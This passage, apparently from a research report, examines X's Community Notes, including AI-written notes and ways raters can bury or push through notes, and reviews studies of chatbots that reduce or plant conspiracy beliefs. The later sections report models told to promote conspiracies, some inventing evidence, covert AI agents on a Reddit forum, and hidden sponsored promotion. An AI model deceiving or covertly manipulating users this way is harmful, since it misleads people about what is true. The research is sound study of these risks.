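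Raters also give less attention to notes on claims that are hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) finds that contributors propose notes on difficult claims as often as on easy ones, but the notes on difficult claims receive about 6.5 fewer ratings and are less likely to reach helpful status. The number of unhelpful ratings hardly changes, which suggests that people skip these notes instead of voting against them. False claims that take hours to disprove are therefore less likely to be corrected than simple ones, such as an old photo presented as new.

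A correction usually appears in the replies to a misleading post long before a Community Note does. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of misleading posts had a debunking reply within two hours, while notes took 24 hours on average. Readers can't easily tell a good reply from a bad one, though, and the rating process that would settle it accounts for much of the delay in notes.

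The delay does the most harm in emergencies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) sampled popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. By then, people had already had to decide whether to evacuate.

Volunteers are leaving as well. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. According to Indicator, the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% in 2025, although the number writing in Japanese grew by 8%.

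### Notes written by AI

Drafting a note means researching a claim, weighing sources and writing two neutral sentences, which language models do well. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, proposed letting both people and models write notes, while only people would rate them. Developers could then train the models on the ratings. The proposal rests on the argument that readers trust notes because of who rates them, not who writes them.

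X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. An AI writer works from lists of posts that users have asked for notes on or questioned in other ways. It must first submit 50 practice notes that pass automatic checks, for example that at least 95% of their links work. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that people found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers have an average hit rate of about 1.4%. Raters see a label on every AI-written note.

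Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes 9 to 10 points out of 100 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. But X showed only 13.1% of the AI's notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. The AI could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings instead of 51, and X's scoring penalty is largest for notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored 0.21 and the human ones 0.18.

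Overall, X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human ones from September 2025 to March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In that period, 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those displayed. AI notes took 304 ratings per displayed note and human notes took 908, so the same number of volunteer ratings got about three times as many AI notes displayed. The most common complaint about the AI notes was that the post didn't need one.

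The share of visible notes written by AI has grown very quickly. An early Tow Center count, published in Columbia Journalism Review, attributed 5–10% of each day's visible notes to eight AI accounts. By June 2026, a single AI writer run by X's own team, Community Writer, produced 52% of all displayed notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by members of that team, describes how it works.

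1. A model estimates which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and the software drops most of the others.
2. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, research the post and draft notes. The team trained one of them on what contributors had found helpful before.
3. Further models reject drafts that seem unnecessary, poorly sourced or similar to notes that raters recently disliked.
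4. Once people start rating the note, the software checks the results every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The Community Writer received only 22% of all ratings, and the number of notes displayed per day from all writers rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI notes mostly add to human ones. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people.

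Speed has improved less evenly. The median post on the longest list was about three hours old when it got there, early enough to act before most of the sharing is over. On the shortest list, where user demand is strongest, the median post was already ten hours old. People also still have to rate the notes. R Street Institute found that the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

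A tool that picks posts by whether a note is likely to win approval will probably focus on posts where Community Notes already succeeds. On the longest list, the Community Writer's first step cut coverage of posts that had earned a helpful note from a person from 73.4% to 55.8%, so it discarded some posts on which people had managed to agree. Indicator raises a related worry, that a handful of bot operators now hold power meant for a community and that their software's biases determine which languages and topics get notes. The Community Writer's public code and its obligation to follow the same rules as other AI writers partly address this worry. But a company that supplies half of the displayed notes strongly influences what its volunteers see, even if they have the final vote.

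Li and colleagues also warned in 2025 that a model trained to win helpful ratings might learn to write notes that are convincing but wrong. The field tests can't rule this out, because they use those ratings to measure quality. There is some independent evidence for the accuracy of human notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 medical study that judged 97% of the notes it examined about Covid and vaccines entirely accurate, but it was published before AI writers joined.

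### Beyond X

Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States and began testing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025, using X's basic algorithm. A few months later it reported that 70,000 contributors had written about 15,000 notes and that it had published around 6% of them, or roughly 900 across the three platforms. TikTok calls its version Footnotes and had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. Google has tested notes on YouTube videos. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, November 2026) still described these companies as having adopted or piloted the model. As Truong and colleagues point out, Meta and TikTok don't give researchers access to their data or algorithms, so the evidence that notes reduce sharing comes almost entirely from X.

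Arora and colleagues tested whether notes from X could protect people elsewhere. They took 340 written claims that had received helpful notes on X in one week of May 2026 and searched for the same claims on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outside services label its posts. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 matching posts. X had already approved a note before 438 of those posts appeared, so a service could have labeled them immediately, with no further rating.

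In a test on live posts, their software for finding such matches found 70.1% of the known matches, and 72.6% of the matches it proposed were correct. About one label in four would therefore have gone on a post that the note didn't fit. X is more cautious and reuses notes only where the same image, video or link appears again. A note reused on another network also reflects an agreement among X's raters that its new readers had no part in, and a note that both sides accept on X may look partisan to people on Bluesky.

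## Can Community Notes be gamed or captured?

A visible Community Note cuts later sharing of a post by roughly half, so people may try to block notes that correct misleading posts they benefit from, or to get misleading notes displayed under accurate posts they dislike. Blocking a note is easier, because X displays one only when both ends of the political spectrum support it, and either end can withhold its support.

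In the earlier invented example, 80% of raters on each side called a note helpful, which gave it a score of 0.46. Suppose each side had 20 raters, 16 of whom found it helpful. If five more people on one side call it unhelpful, approval on that side falls to 64% (16 of 25). The average of the two sides falls to 72%, the score falls to 0.38, and X hides the note, although 32 of its 45 raters found it helpful. Four extra votes would not be enough, because X lets a displayed note fall slightly below 0.40, in some cases to 0.39, before hiding it. Getting a one-sided note displayed is harder, because extra votes from the side that already likes it have no effect.

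### How many dishonest raters it takes

Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters because nobody knows which real notes deserve display or which real raters are honest. They set the true helpfulness and viewpoint of each of 20,000 notes, and the true leniency and viewpoint of each of 10,750 raters. The simulated raters cast 1.8 million ratings, with roughly the same mix of helpful and unhelpful as on X. The researchers then ran X's open-source algorithm on these ratings and compared the notes it chose with the ones that deserved display.

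The Community Notes algorithm made mistakes even when all the raters were honest. In a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it missed at least 30%.

The researchers then added dishonest raters, who judged unhelpful notes normally but marked down any note they thought good enough for display. When about 12% of raters always did this, without coordinating, X's algorithm displayed none of the helpful notes, and every note it did display was unhelpful. When the dishonest raters did this only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to produce the same result.

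To filter out bad raters, X discards the ratings of anyone who agrees with the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. Suppose a cheater rates 30 notes, 15 helpful and 15 unhelpful, and lies about the helpful ones. If the verdicts are correct, the cheater matches 15 of 30 and the filter removes them. But if there are enough cheaters to flip six of the helpful notes to Not Helpful, each cheater matches 21 of 30, or 70%, and stays. If they flip all 15, they match every verdict, and the filter removes the honest raters, who match only half. In the simulation, the filter caught almost all the cheaters until they reached about 12% of raters, then stopped working.

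Most people who want to bury notes care only about those that hurt their own side. When the simulated cheaters marked down only helpful notes with one political slant, about 20% of raters could bury them. X's algorithm displayed about 1% of the targeted notes, down from about 20%, while the other notes were barely affected. The share of cheaters needed fell as low as 5% when honest raters were polarized or rated mostly notes from one side. The filter also did worse against these selective cheaters, and most of the people it removed were honest.

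A platform could look for a sudden drop in displayed notes on one side, but it would need to know which side each note is on, and the algorithm's estimates of that become less accurate during an attack.

The percentages are rough guides because they assume an invented population whose viewpoints fit on a single scale and cheaters who spread their votes randomly over all notes. About 1.3 million people have rated at least one note on X, so 12% would be about 156,000 people, an implausibly large conspiracy. Real campaigns can use far fewer people by concentrating on a few notes. In the invented example above, the five people who buried the note were 11% of its raters.

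### Campaigns to bury notes

A small group seems to have gamed Community Notes during the 2024 British election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together to protect posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others connected with the Conservative Party. They wrote notes saying that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words, and rated 97% of the corrective notes unhelpful. The 84 posts they tried to protect lost their visible notes more often than usual. Some of the group's objections were fair, and some of its attempts failed. Indicator could not find out who was behind the group.

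Some people openly recruit others to vote against notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, which has more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025 a note appeared on one of the channel's X posts, which claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. The channel asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day the note had lost its helpful status. The Tow Center found at least twenty more appeals like this by the channel and one other, but couldn't establish that they changed any verdict. Only subscribers enrolled as contributors could vote.

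Campaigns like these may account for some of the 30% of displayed notes that later disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* examined ratings in the four hours before and after each note appeared. Being displayed increased the number of ratings by 17% for notes that lasted and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. After a note appeared, people who had usually agreed with its writer rated it more favorably, and those who had usually disagreed rated it less favorably. The second group cast only 7.9% of the ratings, but when the researchers reran the algorithm without them, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially.

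Notes on political posts, health posts and posts by influential accounts were especially likely to disappear. People have the most reason to suppress these notes, but they may also disagree about them honestly. The data can't distinguish coordination from ordinary partisanship, though the effect on a reader who no longer sees an accurate note is much the same.

### Synthetic consensus

To get a note published, cheaters have to fake agreement between people who normally disagree, which Selvam and colleagues call synthetic consensus. The algorithm infers a person's viewpoint entirely from past ratings, so a group can rate other notes in ways that make its members look like political opponents. When they later support the same note, the algorithm counts their ratings as agreement between opposing sides.

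In a simulation using X's public data, 100 such accounts came to cover most of the range of viewpoints found among real raters. The researchers then estimated how many recent notes the core algorithm would display after fewer than ten extra ratings.

| Notes that score | Share liftable, using viewpoints the simulated accounts reached | Share liftable, using the full range of real viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
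| Below −0.05 (X calls these Not Helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the lowest half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (not good enough to display) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure that the researchers emphasize is an upper estimate, and 7.0% is closer to what their simulated accounts could have done. Both figures measure notes' scores, not their accuracy. Some notes score poorly because few people have rated them, and readers might benefit from seeing those notes. The simulated accounts could not promote notes that raters had clearly rejected.

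The team also found a flaw in the mathematics. A note's score comes from fitting a straight line through its ratings. If nearly all of a note's supporters are bunched together on one side, a rating of "unhelpful" from someone even farther out on that side can tilt the line and raise the score, though this is rare.

A note pushed through in this way may not last. Once X displays it, many more people see and rate it, and their ratings can get it taken down. Burying a note is harder to undo, because only contributors can see the note and few of them will come across it again.

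### What X does about it, and the cost of cheating

Selvam and colleagues estimated that pushing one note through the core algorithm would cost $30.50. X requires contributors to verify a phone number, and the cheapest American plans cost $3 a month, so ten accounts cost $30. Ten ratings at ten seconds each, paid at California's minimum wage, add 50 cents. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old, so the attacker has to plan ahead.

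X adds several safeguards to the core algorithm:

- Software looks for accounts whose ratings coincide suspiciously often, and can discard their ratings or recompute scores without them. In May 2025 X extended this to coordination between the people who write notes and those who rate them, as BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reported.
- X recomputes each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note then scores too low, it has to collect more ratings.
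- At least four people on each side of the viewpoint scale must find a note helpful. Synthetic consensus meets this requirement almost automatically, so it adds little.
- X recomputes the score using only ratings that it asked for, for example through a notification. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't display the note.

X introduced the last check in response to the research, and it addresses the main weakness, that cheaters choose which notes to rate. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note (an illustrative figure, not X's actual rate), an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts for ten of them to be asked. At $3 each, the accounts would cost $3,000 instead of $30. Random selection is a much better defense than raising the threshold for display, which would hurt honest notes as much as dishonest ones.

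The higher price would stop a prankster but not necessarily a government. In August 2026 X announced that it had found a network of 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts (Nitzberg 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). There is no evidence that any of them could rate notes, but 1,000 accounts would be only 0.5% of such a network. An attacker could also reuse accounts. Pushing through 100 notes in a month with the same 1,000 accounts would cost $3,050, bringing the price back to $30.50 a note. But X's software would have more chances to detect the accounts, and Selvam and colleagues expect this to make sustained attacks more expensive than their estimate.

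Notes with few ratings are also easier to manipulate. If AI writers propose many more notes and the number of raters stays the same, each note may get fewer ratings and so become easier to manipulate.

The safeguards are much better at stopping people from pushing a note through than from burying one. Recomputing scores can keep a suspicious note off a post, but it can't restore an accurate note that opponents have voted down. X's description of the 2025 update also mentions only ratings that help a note win helpful status. Each check can block honest notes too, and the system displays only about a tenth of notes.

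Not all coordination is cheating. Early contributors used an official server on Discord, a chat platform, to draft notes together and set up channels for breaking news. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024) found that the group valued political balance and warned one another about people who misused the system. Software that looks for people who often rate the same notes alike could wrongly flag such a group as colluding.

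### Is it a mistake to publish the code?

X publishes its algorithm and, after 48 hours, every rating, so an attacker can estimate the viewpoints of accounts and notes and practice on a private copy of the system. Selvam and colleagues say this preparation takes practically no computing power, and they see no way to make it take more without giving up openness. The system's makers expected the problem, and they explain in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that a system with open data and an open algorithm can't simply add up votes.

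But the public data and code also helped researchers find the weaknesses. Selvam and colleagues relied on both, and X had started using its new check before they published the flaw. Truong and colleagues, who don't work for X, needed the code to show that the filter breaks down.

Secrecy would make an attack harder to plan, at least until someone worked out the rules by experiment, but it would also prevent the public from telling whether attacks were succeeding. Attackers might even use X's data to learn how the algorithm behaves and then target Meta's version, where outside researchers have no data to detect them.

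The two-day delay in publishing ratings is a reasonable compromise, since it keeps attackers from watching the ratings live but still lets researchers study them. However, it means outsiders will usually discover a campaign after most people have read the post.

### Partisans who check their opponents

Many contributors seem to take part because they enjoy correcting the other side. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reviews research that found contributors judge opponents' posts more harshly, and tend to write notes on those posts and rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. This is strategic use, because they want readers to think worse of a rival.

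The bridging rule can still protect readers when partisans write the notes, because raters on the other side can filter out most of the spin. Suppose left-leaning contributors write 100 notes on right-wing posts, 40 of them accurate and 60 of them spin, and left-leaning raters approve all 100. Right-leaning raters approve 25 of the accurate notes and 3 of the others. A simple vote in a left-leaning crowd would display all 100 notes, of which 40% are accurate. The bridging rule displays only the 28 that both sides approve, of which 89% are accurate, and right-wing readers benefit along with everyone else.

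This works only if people accept accurate corrections of their own side more readily than spin. The medical study that found 97% of the Covid notes it examined accurate suggests that they do, at least on that subject. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, which counts even a note that just misses the threshold as unhelpful, almost 80% of displayed notes were unhelpful when raters were honest but notes were very polarized. In their basic setup, without polarization or cheating, the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved display.

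The rule also loses 15 accurate notes in the example, and partisanship probably makes such losses worse. Truong and colleagues found that the algorithm makes more mistakes when raters stick to notes from their own side than when they seek out notes from the other. Someone who mainly rates notes on opponents' posts will mostly be rating notes from their own side.

The most active Community Notes raters are also the most partisan. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi et al., 2026) analyzed 184 million ratings and found that a fifth of raters cast about four-fifths of them. The paper estimated raters' politics from how they rated notes on posts by known Democrats and Republicans. Raters as a whole leaned slightly Democratic, while the most active tenth split more sharply into two camps and leaned Republican. Active raters also kept returning to the same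 authors, covering about 430 when random choice would have led to 970.

To measure the influence of the most active raters, the researchers reran X's algorithm without them. Leaving out the top ten removed 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%. Leaving out the top 10,000, who are under 1% of all raters, left only a 69% overlap between the old and new lists of Not Helpful notes. Any system would change if it lost its busiest volunteers, so this doesn't mean that the heavy users are cheating, but it does mean that a group wanting influence needs to be diligent more than it needs to be large.

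X tries to discourage blind partisanship by raising a contributor's Rating Impact score when their rating matches a note's final verdict and lowering it when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that this scoring may push people to rate notes the way they expect the verdict to go. The scoring also depends on the verdicts being right. If a campaign changed them, honest raters would lose points and could lose the chance to write notes.

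### When the owner is the one with power

X can influence the notes without fake accounts because it maintains the code, sets the rules for contributors, decides whom to ask for ratings and could end the program at any time. DiResta (2026) writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X also runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. DiResta, who researches online influence and runs a competing AI writer, also says that X's owner, Elon Musk, frequently amplifies conspiracy theories about elections.

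Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no notes on 93.1% of the false claims about the vote that it checked, including some that Musk had promoted, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). This isn't evidence that X interfered, because most proposed notes never appear, whatever the subject, and the two sides are least likely to agree about elections.

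Open code offers some protection against manipulation by the owner, because outsiders can rerun the scoring and compare the results with what X displays. The check based on requested ratings is harder to audit. It makes cheating by outsiders more difficult but gives more weight to people X selects, so its value depends on X choosing them fairly.

### The five tests

Community Notes does well on the adoption test for readers, who all see the same corrections, but it does worse with organized raters. A party that learns to bury notes gains an advantage. If both parties learn to do this, the advantages cancel, but readers lose the corrections on both sides, so Community Notes protects them less as the tactic spreads.

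Community Notes still works even though its code and data are public, and few manipulation detectors could work under those conditions. It also gives attackers a lot of feedback, since anyone can see within hours whether a note has disappeared and can study the ratings two days later.

Burying a note is harder for the people affected to notice than publishing a misleading one. Anyone can see a misleading note and object to it, and contributors can vote it down. When a note is buried, the post looks to ordinary readers like one that nobody ever questioned.

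The harm from capture likewise depends on who captures the system. The main thing a group of raters can do is hide corrections, which leaves readers roughly where they were before Community Notes existed. An owner who wanted to mislead people could do more harm by changing which notes appear while readers still believed that other users had chosen them.

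## Can a chatbot that corrects false beliefs also plant them?

A user can tell a corrective chatbot what they believe and why, and the model answers those reasons with specific evidence. Community Notes can't do this because it shows every reader of a post the same short text. Suppose a man believes that his city drugs the tap water to keep people docile, because a leaked memo mentions "dosing" and his brother has had headaches since moving there. A note might say that the city adds only chlorine. A chatbot could also explain that "dosing" is the engineers' ordinary word for adding chlorine, and ask whether the headaches began before the move.

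### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this method on Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

1. Participants described the theory in their own words, along with the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
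3. The researchers put the theory, the reasons and the rating into the model's instructions and told it to change the person's mind.
4. The two exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
5. Participants rated the theory again.

A control group, 40% of the sample, talked with the model about the American medical system, cats and dogs, or firefighters.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. Afterwards, 27% of them rated it below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. A second experiment found a difference of 12.3 points. In both experiments, belief fell by about a fifth. The effect had not significantly faded when the researchers returned to the first group after ten days and after two months. They also had a professional fact-checker assess 128 of the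 model's claims, of which 127 were rated true and one misleading.

*Science*, which published the paper, later warned readers about the paper's data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis didn't apply the screening rules as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

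A model arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the method on new theories, within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more than after an unrelated chat, roughly half the earlier effect, and by about 6 points more than after a static list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more on urging people to wait for them. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second one two months later, but the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a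 mass shooting that followed.

The participants in these studies were survey takers, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that few committed believers are likely to seek out such a chatbot. But for those who do talk to one, the evidence seems to matter more than who presents it. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversation and found that the effect held up in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the effect also occurs when people think the AI is a human. This raises the question of what happens when the evidence is false.

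### The same method in reverse

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they felt unsure about, so their belief could rise or fall. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. In a fact-check, 91% of the theories were rated false.

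The table gives the change in belief on the 100-point scale. The first three rows come from separate experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The others come from one experiment whose instructions explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | How often it argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief when told to argue for it | Change in belief when told to argue against it |
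|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o planted beliefs about as effectively as it removed them, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which promoted a theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to and argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points.

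Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to plant false beliefs by roughly two-thirds and barely affected its ability to correct them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the conspiracy theory it was meant to promote. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as the ordinary version's, because true statements can mislead too. For example, a chatbot can say that the CIA once ran secret mind-control experiments and destroyed many of the records. Both claims would pass a fact-check, but they could lead a listener to conclude that the CIA must be doing the same today.

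After promoting a theory, the chatbot told participants in a second conversation that it had misled them, and it rebutted its false claims. This correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving people slightly more skeptical than when they started. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior, was 99% sure after the first conversation, and was 10% sure after the correction.

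But these corrections came right away and reached everybody who had heard the false claims. Outside an experiment, many people would never see one. If a chatbot like the ordinary GPT-4o raises belief by 11.9 points and a correction lowers it by 15.4, the correction has to reach about 77% of the audience to bring average belief back to where it began. That assumes the correction works as well weeks later as it did minutes later, which the experiments didn't test.

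### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes chatbots persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations changed opinions 41–52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 percentage points to the shift in opinion. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6. Two cheaper methods did more. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. The other method used a second model, trained on past conversations to predict which replies would change minds, to choose the best of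 at least 12 drafts at every turn. This added 2.3 points for models that anyone can download. It made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024.

Fact-checking software rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but the accuracy of a later version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it concentrated on facts and evidence. Choosing the most persuasive drafts also made the downloadable models slightly less accurate. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model and method, compared with 16% on average.

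Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing. The number of claims mattered much more, and models that make more claims apparently get more of them wrong.

Newer models can be more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with 56 elite competitive debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human typing speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had practiced against it. In a separate test with real money, AI raised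 donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per £1 available, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the next five to ten months, so a single conversation may matter less than daily use of a chatbot.

### Does the truth have an edge?

An optimist might say that none of this matters much, because chatbots give the truth an advantage that it didn't have when good arguments took time to write. The argument goes like this:

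1. True claims have more and better evidence behind them than false ones.
2. A chatbot has to work with the evidence that exists.
3. People can tell good evidence from bad.
4. Therefore a chatbot that argues for the truth will usually persuade people more than one that argues for a falsehood.

The claim that truth has better evidence holds up. When the ordinary GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, 4.5% of its claims were false, compared with 22.8% when it argued for them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI models debating each other were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favored, though their arguments for the opposite positions tended to be rated higher in quality.

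However, a chatbot keeps to the existing evidence only if its maker or operator makes it do so. When their instructions allowed it, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 made mostly false claims and still raised belief by 16 and 21 points, respectively.

The weakest premise is that people can tell good evidence from bad. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people reasoning questions and then had them discuss five of their answers with an assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed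 the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who didn't learn it followed the unreliable assistant 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, so they hadn't noticed which assistant was reliable. Being right helped an assistant only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

So the argument fails as a general rule, but the truth still has some narrower advantages. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of the people whom the chatbot argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would share it. The proportion willing to post in favor of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after conversations against it, but rose by only 4 to 9 points after conversations in its favor, depending on the model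 and excluding GPT-5.2. These were mock posts, but people may be more careful with claims that could embarrass them in public.

If honest and dishonest groups both run chatbots, their effects on private belief might roughly cancel out, while the posts that other people see would still favor the truth. Requiring models to make only accurate claims would add to this advantage, but only on chatbots whose makers or operators enforce the rule.

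### The operator decides the direction

Companies, political parties and government agencies can all build a chatbot on someone else's model by giving it instructions, often called a system prompt, that the user normally never sees. In the conspiracy experiments, the corrective chatbot and the one that planted beliefs ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. Models rarely refuse this kind of work. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots argued about immigration and the minimum wage, and they carried out the persuasion task in every conversation.

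Users have trouble noticing such instructions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an eBook catalog as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular eBook readers each pick a free book from it. The table shows how often they chose a sponsored one.

| How participants looked for a book | Chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
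| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

The warning and label made no statistically significant difference. Hiding the promotion made it less effective, but still far more effective than search placement. Only about 15% of the people shown the hidden promotion reported noticing any bias.

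A chatbot's manner also reveals little about whether it is promoting false beliefs. In the first conspiracy experiment, people rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked them, and as no more biased, though the debunking chatbots got slightly better ratings across all four experiments. A chatbot that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate, because its operator can change its instructions at any time. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 24 people talked to an assistant that had been right four times and then argued for a wrong answer. Their confidence moved an average of 46 points toward the wrong answer.

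Corrective and manipulative chatbots are therefore almost indistinguishable by Jervis's test. Some operators don't even reveal that they are using a chatbot. In a heavily criticized field experiment, researchers covertly ran AI agents on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes the tactics those agents used before the project ended.

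### What would let users tell?

In two studies with 3,208 participants, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning reduced the effect of political chatbots. But in the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so general distrust would probably make corrections less effective as well as lies. A better remedy would help users tell corrections from lies.

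The 2024 debunking paper suggested that operators disclose the model's prompt and any special training. A journalist could then report, for example, that a health chatbot had been instructed to cast doubt on vaccines. But the public would need proof that the published prompt is the one in use, and a prompt can leave out a good deal. In the British experiments, a second model picked the most persuasive drafts, a step outside the prompt. Disclosure mainly helps people who investigate chatbots professionally. It does little for someone in the middle of a conversation, judging by how many people chose books clearly labeled "Sponsored".

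Forethought proposes that independent testers publicly rank models on what it calls epistemic virtues, including freedom from bias, flattery and manipulation. One method, the flip test, changes a single detail in a prompt and checks whether the answer changes too. A tester might describe the same factory accident 200 times, naming the chatbot's own maker as the factory's owner in half the descriptions and a competitor in the other half. If the chatbot calls the accident serious in 30% of the first group and 60% of the second, it favors its maker. Forethought would change the methods periodically so that companies couldn't train their models to pass a fixed test.

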